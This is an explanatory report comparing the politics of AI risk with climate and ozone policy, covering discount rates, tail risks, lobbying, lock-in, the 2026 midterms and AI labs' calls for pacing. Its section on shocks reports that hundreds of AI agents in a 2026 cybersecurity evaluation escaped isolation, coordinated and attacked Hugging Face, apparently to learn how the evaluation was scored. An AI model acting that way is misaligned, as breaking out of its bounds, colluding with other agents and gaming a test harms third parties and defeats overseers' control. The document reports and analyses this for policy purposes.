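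| When the loss arrives | Value today at 1.4% (Stern) | Value today at 5.5% (Nordhaus) |
|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | $933 billion | $765 billion |
| In 25 years | $706 billion | $262 billion |
| In 100 years | $249 billion | $4.7 billion |

A loss a century away counts for 53 times as much under Stern's discount rate as under Nordhaus's higher one. The higher rate gave governments a respectable reason to go slowly. Nordhaus recalls in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that most studies of this type recommended modest emissions cuts at first and deeper ones in later decades.

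The philosopher John Broome argues in Scientific American's *The Ethics of Climate Change* that choosing a discount rate is an ethical judgment. He accepts that extra goods do less for richer people, but he rejects pure time preference, because the date of a harm doesn't change how bad it is. Economists who take their rates from financial markets say they are leaving the ethics to the public. Broome replies that markets mostly reflect people's impatience, which is a poor guide to what they think they owe their grandchildren. Leigh shows that the results are odd if governments discount lives as they discount money. At 5% a year, Christopher Columbus would count for more than all 8 billion people alive now.

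For AI, this dispute matters much less if the danger is close. The two rates give nearly the same answer over five years, though the choice between them starts to matter if the danger is 25 years off. AI might also speed up growth, which would raise the discount rate. If consumption grew by 10% a year, Nordhaus's other values would give a rate of 21.5%, and a $1 trillion loss in five years would be worth $378 billion. That is still 80 times the value his original rate gives to the same loss a century away.

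Governments do not need to care about future generations at all to justify spending on AI safety, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American output per head. The right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending helps:

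s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

In Jones's simpler model, the share of income to spend on reducing the risk is roughly the product of three numbers: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, the size of the risk, and the value of life in years of consumption. Cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180 give a share of about 1.8%. In his fuller model, which assumes that the danger arrives in ten years, the recommended share is 15.8% of GDP in the central case. When he varied the assumptions at random, the average was above 8%.

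The effectiveness figure is the weak point, since nobody knows how much a given sum would reduce the risk. Jones assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove between 0% and 99% of the avoidable risk. When the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the optimal spending in his model is zero. His result still means that a government that delays action on a near-term AI danger cannot easily justify the delay by citing the discount rate.

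### Small chances of extreme loss

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, thought that the worst outcomes mattered more than the discount rate. Economists had been arguing about discounting as if they knew the damage well enough to discount it. He averaged 22 studies of climate sensitivity and got a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by more than 7 °C, and a 1% chance of more than 10 °C. Adding the gases that thawing soils might release raised those temperatures to roughly 10 °C and 20 °C, though he called the numbers "unbelievably crude".

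Weitzman's argument depends on the difference between thin and fat tails. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as people's heights, the probability of extreme cases falls so fast that a planner can ignore them. In a fat-tailed one, it falls more slowly. People have little experience of extreme outcomes, so when they don't know how a system works, their estimates should keep a fat tail. Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption about wellbeing, that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero. The value of setting something aside for the worst case then becomes infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem". A finite answer requires a limit on how bad the end of civilization would be, and that limit can affect the result more than the discount rate does.

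Nordhaus replied that a fat tail is not enough. In his simplified version, the probability of consumption falling to a very low level c is proportional to c^k, where a smaller k means a fatter tail, and α measures people's aversion to risk. The expected loss stays finite as long as:

k + 2 − α > 0

It is finite with k = 1.5 and α = 2.5, but infinite with k = 1 and α = 3.5. Nordhaus also objected that the infinite version would oblige the world to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance of a collision. His argument about infinity is the stronger one. He agreed, though, that extreme outcomes can matter a great deal, and that weaker claim is enough for most of what Weitzman wanted. The temperatures are out of date, because the IPCC has since narrowed its range for climate sensitivity.

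Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other possible disasters but found climate change more worrying than any of them. He admitted that this ranking might be little more than intuition, though he gave reasons for placing two of the others lower. Astronomers know how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes, so modified crops are unlikely to overrun wild plants. Advanced AI has no comparable track record, so by the standard he applied to asteroids, it now seems to fit his argument at least as well as climate change does.

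An essay in *Resources*, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, applies a later version of the argument to AI. Its author does not claim to know how likely a catastrophe is but thinks that even a small chance justifies guardrails. The essay calls AI "climate change on steroids", because both dangers are global and may be irreversible, but the worst climate outcomes are decades or centuries away while some AI experts expect a catastrophe within several years.

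This shows that the danger deserves attention, but not which policy would reduce it. Nordhaus noticed that the dismal theorem contains no policies. The severity of the worst outcomes is a reason to adopt a rule only if the rule makes them less likely. The argument has also had little political success, and the same essay concedes that most of economists' climate proposals, including carbon prices, have still not been adopted.

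### Learning from a disaster that has never happened

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, has an explanation for why such arguments persuade so few people. In a "tragedy of the commons", each fisherman has a reason to catch too much, and the stock collapses. But catches shrink and prices rise before the collapse, so people who notice can agree on limits. A rare catastrophe may give no such warning. Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, called this the "tragedy of the uncommons". He counted the Montreal Protocol among the cases in which people managed to protect something they shared.

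Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, describes several reasons for the neglect. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall a disaster that has never happened (the "unavailability heuristic"). Concern also does not rise in step with the number of victims ("mass numbing"). Penalties deter badly ("underdeterrence") because no company could pay for the end of civilization, and there might be no court left to order payment. The public usually worries more than experts do about vivid dangers it has experienced, but Wiener expects experts to worry more about uncommons risks.

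Wiener bases the case for precaution on the inability to learn from experience rather than on uncertainty. On that view, AI extinction risk calls for more precaution than ordinary warming, because people can watch the planet warm and adjust, but nobody could adjust after an extinction. There are objections, some of which he raised himself in the earlier review. Psychologists have found that people sometimes exaggerate rare and dreaded dangers instead of ignoring them. The list of imaginable catastrophes is also endless, so somebody has to choose which ones to guard against, and an effort to prevent one can cause another.

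### Which AI harms fit the climate pattern

AI could do harm in several ways that differ in speed and in who suffers:

| Harm | Speed | Who suffers | Does it fit the climate pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of control or large-scale misuse | Perhaps days to months | Potentially everyone | Poorly; it is closer to Wiener's uncommons |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Years to decades | Almost everyone, a little at a time | Closely |
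| Job losses | Months to years | Workers in particular occupations | Partly |
| Present incidents | Usually at once | Particular people or firms | Poorly |

An engineered pandemic or an AI system that escaped control would do its damage sooner than carbon emissions, which can cause harm a century after the decision that caused them. The developers, and the politicians who failed to stop them, could be among the victims, so they cannot leave the damage to foreigners or future generations as people can with carbon. That ought to make them more careful, but people might also lack the signals that would let them correct a mistake.

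Gradual loss of influence resembles climate change much more closely. Grey and Segerie distinguish "decisive" systemic risks, which arrive abruptly, from "accumulative" ones, which include people losing the ability to do things for themselves, AI-generated content making it hard to tell what is true, and power becoming concentrated among a few people. No single system has to misbehave for these harms to occur. Each manager who hands a decision to an AI saves time today, and each decision is too small to object to. If most people ended up with no say over their own affairs, they could not trace it to one company or product. Carbon dioxide accumulates in much the same way, and the lessons from climate policy apply most directly to this kind of risk.

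Workers who lose their jobs know they have been harmed, even if they can't be sure whether AI or a weak economy is to blame. They live in particular districts, they vote, and some belong to unions. The *Resources* essay predicts that large job losses will bring a public backlash at elections, and cites as an early sign the dozen or more American states that have considered moratoria on building data centres. This pressure could build quickly, but it might lead to laws that protect jobs without making an AI catastrophe any less likely.

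Present AI incidents, such as a car crash or a biased hiring program, have identifiable victims who can sue. Grey and Segerie cite a public database of more than 1,000 such incidents. Existing laws can deal with many of them, and the incidents give people experience with AI failures. It is unclear how much people can learn about catastrophe from that experience, because a car that misreads a road sign has little in common with a system that hides its intentions from its makers.

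### Whether shocks end the delay

Many people who expect slow action on AI hope that an alarming event will speed it up, and they often cite the ozone hole. In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third, which no model had predicted. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol 28 months later.

The ozone hole was less decisive for the 1987 Montreal Protocol than the timing suggests. By the time the discovery was published, the United States had banned most CFC spray cans for seven years, and governments had adopted the Vienna Convention two months before. In 1987 scientists still disagreed about what caused the hole. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later wrote that the negotiators never discussed Antarctica and relied on models of the global ozone layer instead. The hole probably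 helped by alarming the public. It did more for the tighter limits of 1990, because by then research flights had linked the ozone loss to chlorine. It also returned every spring, which helped keep the public aware of it.

Climate disasters have killed far more people than the ozone hole had by 1987. Broome mentions 35,000 deaths in the European heat wave of 2003 and 240 million people affected by floods in China in 1998. Neither disaster led to a new binding limit on global emissions. Any single heat wave could have other causes, and the next one may come years later in another country.

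Surveys and votes suggest that disasters change opinion only slightly and briefly. Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin found in 2012 that when the past week had been 3 °F warmer than normal, Americans were one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of global warming, but the effect faded quickly. In 2016, David Konisky and two colleagues matched American survey answers to storm records and found slightly more concern about climate change after recent extreme weather, but no effect from events further back. Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger (2020) studied votes in California and found that support for costly environmental ballot measures was 5 to 6 percentage points higher within 5 kilometres of a recent wildfire. The increase was almost entirely in Democratic areas, and the effect was close to zero beyond 15 kilometres.

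The effect of direct experience can last longer when people's own money is at stake. Justin Gallagher (2014) found that Americans bought more flood insurance in the year after a flood, but sales returned to their old level within a decade. Governments forget too. Leigh lists SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika as warning shots, yet many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment or testing when COVID arrived.

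AI had its own shock in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

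The break-in was a better signal than most present incidents because it involved many systems acting together against their developer's wishes, which is part of what people fear from loss of control. It was a weak public shock, because its target was a company most voters had never heard of and it produced no image like the satellite pictures of the ozone hole. The White House Accord followed about ten weeks later, but it is voluntary, and the break-in was only one possible reason for it. The *Resources* essay had already described Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company restricted in April because of its hacking ability, as a warning shot for policymakers.

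AI incidents also will not recur as reliably as the ozone hole did. A developer can fix the weakness behind one incident, and the next may look so different that people do not connect the two. In the ozone case, diplomats had adopted a convention and gone on to negotiate limits, so public alarm could influence those talks. There are no such talks on limits for AI.

The July break-in may stay in the courts longer than it stayed in the news. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit can take years, and if this one succeeds, OpenAI will be held liable for a failure that fell short of a catastrophe.

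## How much each industry stood to lose, and how it used its influence

Scattered victims explain why few people pressed for limits on carbon. The strength of the resistance needs a separate explanation, and the economist Mancur Olson supplied the standard one in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a lobbying campaign succeeds, every member of the group benefits, including those who paid nothing. That encourages free riding, which means leaving the cost of a shared benefit to others while enjoying the benefit. A group escapes the problem most easily when one member gains so much that paying the whole bill alone still makes sense:

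F × V > C

Suppose a campaign costs $10 million and saves an industry $200 million. If the industry consisted of five equal companies, each would gain $40 million, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still come out ahead. With a thousand equal companies, each would gain only $200,000, too little to justify paying for the campaign alone, so somebody would first have to set up a trade association and collect dues.

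CFC makers proved easier to beat than fossil fuel producers, even though five companies dominated CFC production and thousands produce coal, oil and gas. A small group of companies can organize more easily, and the CFC makers did organize early and resist controls for about a decade. But governments also find it easier to bargain with five companies than with thousands, and how long companies keep fighting depends on what they stand to lose.

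### Owners of assets that a policy would destroy

The potential loss of asset value is central to Colgan, Green and Hale's theory in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*. They think scholars have paid too much attention to free riding between states and too little to distributive conflict, the struggle within a country between those who gain and those who lose from a policy. This conflict is between owners of "climate-forcing" assets, such as oil fields and beef farms, which lose value if governments cut emissions, and owners of "climate-vulnerable" assets, such as coastal property and fisheries, which lose value if governments don't. Labour counts as an asset too, so a coal miner's skills are climate-forcing, like the mine.

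They call the conflict "existential" when an owner could completely lose something of central importance. A manufacturer can live with a higher tariff, but a coal company has nothing left to sell if a country gives up coal. They use this to explain why Saudi Arabia tried to undermine the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C of warming. Saudi Arabia wanted no country to cut emissions, because cuts anywhere reduce the value of its oil, whereas a free rider would have been happy to let other countries cut theirs.

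The theory also predicts that a policy that makes some assets more valuable will give their owners more power in the next political fight, so a subsidy for solar panels should create companies that defend it. Green has since extended the argument in a book. According to the University of Toronto's *Existential Politics*, she finds that owners of green assets are still fewer and politically weaker than owners of fossil fuel assets, who stand to lose trillions. She wants to use international tax, finance and trade institutions to create more owners of green assets.

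The theory seems better at predicting who will fight than who will win. Most of the factories and power projects that followed the American clean energy tax credits of 2022 went to Republican districts, but a Republican Congress cut the credits short three years later.

The owners who would lose from strict limits on AI are easy to identify. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports valuations of close to $1 trillion each for OpenAI and Anthropic. It puts the whole American AI market's revenue at about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, over $100 billion in 2026. Investors value the two companies together at roughly 20 times even the higher figure, which makes sense only if they expect enormous growth. A binding limit on how capable models may become could destroy much of that value even if every existing product stayed on sale.

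Investors may already see politics as a threat to these assets. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) links the fall to the election, although share prices seldom fall for only one reason.

The owners of assets that AI threatens include workers whose jobs it could do and people who live beside data centres. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that month. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, would threaten everybody's assets, so no group has a special reason to pay for a campaign to prevent it. If the theory is right, most organized opposition to AI will be about jobs, land and electricity bills.

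### The industries by the same measures

CFCs brought in only about 2% of the revenue of DuPont, the largest producer. DuPont sold roughly $600 million worth of CFCs a year in the late 1980s, and its total sales in 1987 were about $30.5 billion. About a third of those sales came from Conoco, an oil company DuPont had bought in 1981. Excluding Conoco, the CFC share was closer to 3%. Either way, DuPont could stop making CFCs and carry on much as before.

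The companies that used CFCs had more at stake than the companies that made them. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry lobby, said that $28 billion a year of American goods and services, more than 700,000 jobs and $135 billion of equipment depended on CFCs. The lobby had reason to choose high numbers, but even $28 billion was only about 0.6% of the American economy.

| Measure | CFCs, late 1980s | Fossil fuels | Frontier AI |
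|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Five companies dominated | Thousands, though 57 companies and state producers account for 80% of recent carbon dioxide | About ten frontier developers, mostly American and Chinese |
| Share of a producer's revenue at stake | About 2% at DuPont | Nearly all for coal companies and most oil companies | Nearly all at OpenAI and Anthropic, far less at Google and Meta |
| Share of the economy | About 0.6% in the US, including users | Oil and gas sales equal 3 to 4% of world output; fossil fuels supply about 80% of energy | Revenue of 0.1 to 0.3% of US output, but much larger investment |
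| Jobs | Over 700,000 in the US, including users | About 32 million worldwide in 2022 | Thousands at the developers, many more in chips, construction and customer firms |
| Substitutes | Ready within a few years for most uses | Cheap for electricity, harder for steel and aviation | Weaker models for many jobs, but not for winning a race |

AI resembles the ozone case in its small number of producers, but the climate case in how much its specialist developers could lose. Google and Meta fall between the two cases in what they could lose. Like DuPont, they have other large businesses, since both earn most of their money from advertising. But Google has to worry that a rival with better AI will take over search, while DuPont's nylon business was never at risk from a rival with better CFCs.

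The revenue figures understate how much money the economy has committed to AI. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent around $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, about ten times that year's American AI revenue, though not all of it was for AI and some was spent abroad. At the end of 2025, the seven biggest technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, while energy companies made up about 3%. A rule that hurt AI could therefore reduce the retirement savings of millions of Americans.

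Even so, stock market value is a poor guide to political strength. Oil, gas and coal companies account for just 3% of it but keep winning in Congress, partly because they employ many people in states whose senators then defend them. OpenAI and Anthropic have relatively few employees, many of them around San Francisco, so AI has a narrower base of support than fossil fuels, at least until more districts depend on it.

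### How a society comes to depend on a technology

An industry doesn't need to lobby if abandoning its product has become too expensive. This is lock-in, the growing cost of changing course once equipment, jobs and habits depend on a technology. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argues that technologies and institutions developed together and now hold each other in place, even where low-carbon alternatives have apparent advantages. Cars illustrate how this works:

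1. Factories learn to build petrol cars cheaply. More drivers make it worth opening more filling stations, and more filling stations make a car more useful.
2. Engineers and mechanics train on petrol engines, so anyone who wants to build or repair something else has trouble finding staff.
3. Governments build roads, write standards around existing cars and tax fuel to pay for more roads. Highway agencies then have an income that grows with driving.
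4. Families move to suburbs where they can't shop without a car. They buy more cars and vote for more roads, which brings more business to the factories.

A better engine has to overcome all four at once. *Carbon Lock-In*, by Seto, Davis and colleagues, explains that carbon is a particularly bad case because the equipment costs so much and lasts so long. A coal power station can run for 40 years. In 2019 Dan Tong and colleagues calculated that existing power stations, factories and vehicles would release 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if their owners ran them as usual until they wore out. Those emissions alone would exceed the carbon budget then left for limiting warming to 1.5 °C.

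Ozone policy also faced lock-in, because the United States had $135 billion worth of equipment that used CFCs. The Montreal Protocol limited the production and trade of CFCs but let owners keep using their existing equipment. People could keep an old refrigerator running, with recycled CFCs if necessary, until they were ready to replace it.

AI equipment ages much faster than a coal power station. The large cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, and Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips about once a year. If governments restricted sales of new chips, most existing chips would be obsolete or worn out within a decade. The buildings and the power stations that supply them would last longer, but owners could use them for other kinds of computing.

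Chips' short lives also give their owners a reason to resist even a brief delay. Two idle years would use up 5% of a coal plant's life but at least a third of a chip's. A pause on developing new models would cost the owners less than leaving the chips idle, because they could still use them to run existing models.

A trained AI model is a file that does not wear out and costs almost nothing to copy. Once a developer has published the file, no government can recall every copy. A phase-out of AI models would therefore be harder to enforce than the phase-out of CFCs, which users could keep buying only if chemical plants kept making them.

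Companies and governments could come to depend on AI in the ways Unruh describes. A firm that lets AI do the work of junior programmers will have few senior ones in ten years. An army that plans its operations with AI will be reluctant to plan without it. Dozens of American states already give tax breaks to data centres. But customers can often switch easily between developers' models, so they depend on having good AI more than on any one company. A cap on future capability would let them keep the systems they already use. Lock-in is therefore a much bigger obstacle to withdrawing systems than to capping the next generation, though the longer governments wait, the more capable the systems people depend on will be.

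### Climate lobbying, 2000 to 2016

American lobbyists must report their clients and how much they earn. Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, searched nearly two million records for terms such as "global warming", "carbon" and "fuel economy", and found 64,162 reports that used them. For each year, he took the share of a sector's reports that mentioned climate and counted the same share of its lobbying money as spending on climate. By this estimate, climate lobbying totaled just over $2 billion in 2016 dollars, or 3.9% of all federal lobbying spending. Electric utilities spent $554 million, fossil fuel companies $370 million and transport companies $252 million. Together with the general business lobbies, these sectors outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about 10 to 1.

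Companies seem to spend heavily on climate lobbying when a binding law looks likely, rather than whenever the issue is being discussed. Spending totaled $57.7 million in 2003 and 2004, when no climate bill had much chance. It rose to $715.5 million in 2009 and 2010, when Democrats controlled Congress and the White House and the House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American emissions. In 2013 and 2014, members of Congress introduced almost as many climate bills as in 2009 and 2010, but spending was only a third as high because a divided government was unlikely to pass any of them.

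The totals don't separate lobbying for the bill from lobbying against it. Utilities with a lot of natural gas lobbied for it, while those with a lot of coal lobbied against it. Brulle also left out spending on advertising, think tanks and campaigns to mobilize voters. Colgan and colleagues cite an estimate that five private oil companies spend more than $200 million a year on climate-related lobbying, which suggests how much spending a narrow definition of lobbying can miss.

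Brulle did not test whether lobbying works. He cites a study by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, who followed 98 issues in Washington and found that money had few consistent effects. Existing rules usually survived regardless of which side spent more, which favors companies trying to block a new law over those trying to get one passed.

### AI lobbying in Washington and Brussels

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, while Google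 and Microsoft, which spend more, stayed near their usual levels of $6.5 million and $5 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company.

AI lobbying spending is still far below the $362 million spent on climate lobbying in 2009. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, or $80 million a year at that rate. The comparison is rough because the $80 million covers everything these companies lobby about, including social media, but leaves out all other organizations that lobby on AI.

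Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an exaggeration, since Anthropic, one of the three companies in POGO's total, also funds campaigns for regulation.

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the technology industry's own declarations in the EU's lobbying register. The total was €151 million a year in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. It covers lobbying on every digital law, not just the AI Act.

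### The 2026 midterm elections

AI companies and their investors have put more money into elections than the newer developers have put into lobbying. They work mainly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center counted over $180 million in AI industry gifts to super PACs and to related groups that can hide their donors.

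Of the two main networks, Leading the Future favours light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. As Olson would have expected, a few people with a great deal at stake are paying for a campaign that would benefit a whole industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit, on condition that the money not go to elections.

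The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI developers. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost, and the spending against him may have contributed, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and did not oppose regulation.

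After that, the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end, according to Stan. Among competitive races, it spent the most on supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the race. Stan puts the spending for Graham at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million.

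White found that the side backed by AI or cryptocurrency money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. Most of that money came from cryptocurrency companies, so the total is weak evidence about AI. One exception was in Colorado, where the Democrat Manny Rutinel won with help from groups that favour AI regulation.

These results are weak evidence that voters punished the AI industry. Democrats did well across the country, and many of the industry's losing candidates were Republicans who might have lost anyway. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, however, credits opposition to data centres with shaping some key races. At the least, the industry's money failed to protect its candidates from a bad year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Money spent on safe seats might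 still help the industry later, since it can win the goodwill of candidates who were certain to win anyway.

### The fight over state AI laws

Leading the Future's main goal is federal pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Because Congress has passed no limits of its own, pre-emption could leave frontier developers in the United States with no binding safety rules. In the ozone case, Oregon voted to ban CFC spray cans in 1975, three years before the federal ban.

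The House of Representatives approved a ten-year freeze on state AI laws in May 2025, as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders were circulating similar language by November. They failed to get it into the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding.

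An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has repeatedly opposed federal attempts to pre-empt state AI laws and argues that neither a president nor a federal agency has the power to erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The most clearly bipartisan attempt to override state AI laws came in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the override would last three years. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft covers state laws on AI development.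 Those are the laws that matter most for catastrophic risk. At the rate METR measured in November, AI time horizons would double ten times during the three years.

So far the industry has failed to get pre-emption through Congress. Baumgartner's finding about existing rules suggests one reason. Companies that oppose a climate bill only need Congress to do nothing, but once states have passed AI laws, doing nothing leaves those laws in force. The new Congress may try to pass stricter rules, though Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that they would have to survive a presidential veto. He hopes the need to avoid a veto will produce a lighter federal law. States would then care a great deal whether that law set a minimum standard or replaced their own laws.

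### What the money changed

The best estimate of what lobbying achieved comes from the Waxman-Markey bill, which passed the House in 2009 and failed in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for and against it, according to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. To estimate how much each company stood to gain or lose, the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode compared share prices with the betting odds at the time that such a bill would pass, as emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* explains. For example, if a company's shares fell by 0.5% whenever the bill's chances rose by 5 percentage points, investors in effect expected the company to lose 10% of its value if the bill became law.

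Researchers used a model of how companies compete through lobbying to estimate its effect on the Waxman–Markey climate bill. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from the University of Chicago's energy institute (EPIC), reports that lobbying lowered the bill's chances of passing from 55% to 42%. Companies expected to gain from the bill spent more in total, but those expected to lose lobbied more effectively per dollar. The 13-point drop added about $60 billion in expected climate damage. That is a large effect, but even without lobbying the bill would have had a 45% chance of failing. The estimate also depends on the model and covers only one bill.

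Nobody has produced a similar estimate for AI, but some bills changed after companies lobbied against them. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in return for changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. California's SB 1047 had contained a similar ban, which was left out of the law that replaced it. Both states ended up requiring companies to disclose information instead of limiting what they may release. Industry pressure probably contributed, but Hochul also wanted New York's rules to match California's, and it is impossible to tell how much each mattered.

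Lobbying over the EU AI Act had mixed results. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for the makers of general-purpose models. Two young AI companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, were lobbying for lighter rules. The European Parliament rejected the proposal, and the duties became law. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused to delay the duties for general-purpose models, which include the rules on systemic risk, the part of the Act that matters most for preventing a catastrophe. It later proposed more time for high-risk uses.

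Campaign Legal Center also argues that the AI industry's gifts to Trump's inauguration in early 2025 clearly gave the industry influence over policy. That could be true of some decisions, but not of the best-known one, the repeal of President Biden's AI order. The Republican platform had promised that repeal in July 2024, months before the gifts.

AI companies could afford to spend far more than they have. Super PACs spent $79 million on the AI industry's behalf across 68 congressional races this election cycle, about 0.003% of the value technology shares lost in the days after the election. If AI spending follows the pattern Brulle found for climate, the industry will spend much more when Congress comes close to passing a binding limit.

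## AI companies that ask for a slowdown

Exxon's scientists forecast global warming accurately while the company questioned such forecasts in public. By contrast, several chief executives and more than a thousand employees of frontier AI developers warned publicly during 2026 that AI might advance beyond human control. They asked governments for ways to slow it down while their companies kept building it.

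Most of them want pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Few want to stop.

### The appeals of 2026

On 4 June, Anthropic published a blog post by Jack Clark, one of its founders, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute. They warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, and gave internal company figures. Quartz reports that Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. In a survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that AI had roughly quadrupled their output. Such estimates deserve some suspicion, because experienced programmers in a 2025 experiment by METR believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Scientific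 American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* reports that some critics of the post were unconvinced.

Clark and Favaro wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, but Anthropic did not offer to pause alone. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need to be able to check that the others had too. The company admitted that this would be hard, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever cheated could take the lead.

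On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, 1,224 employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. *More than 1,200 AI workers* (Nolan, 2026) lists among the signatories Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites a count that puts the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's xAI was absent.

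The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that they were understating a danger that could kill everyone. Mowshowitz thought the mild wording was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act. The mild wording also makes the signatures weaker evidence, since someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary could sign in good conscience.

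Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons to slow down now. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

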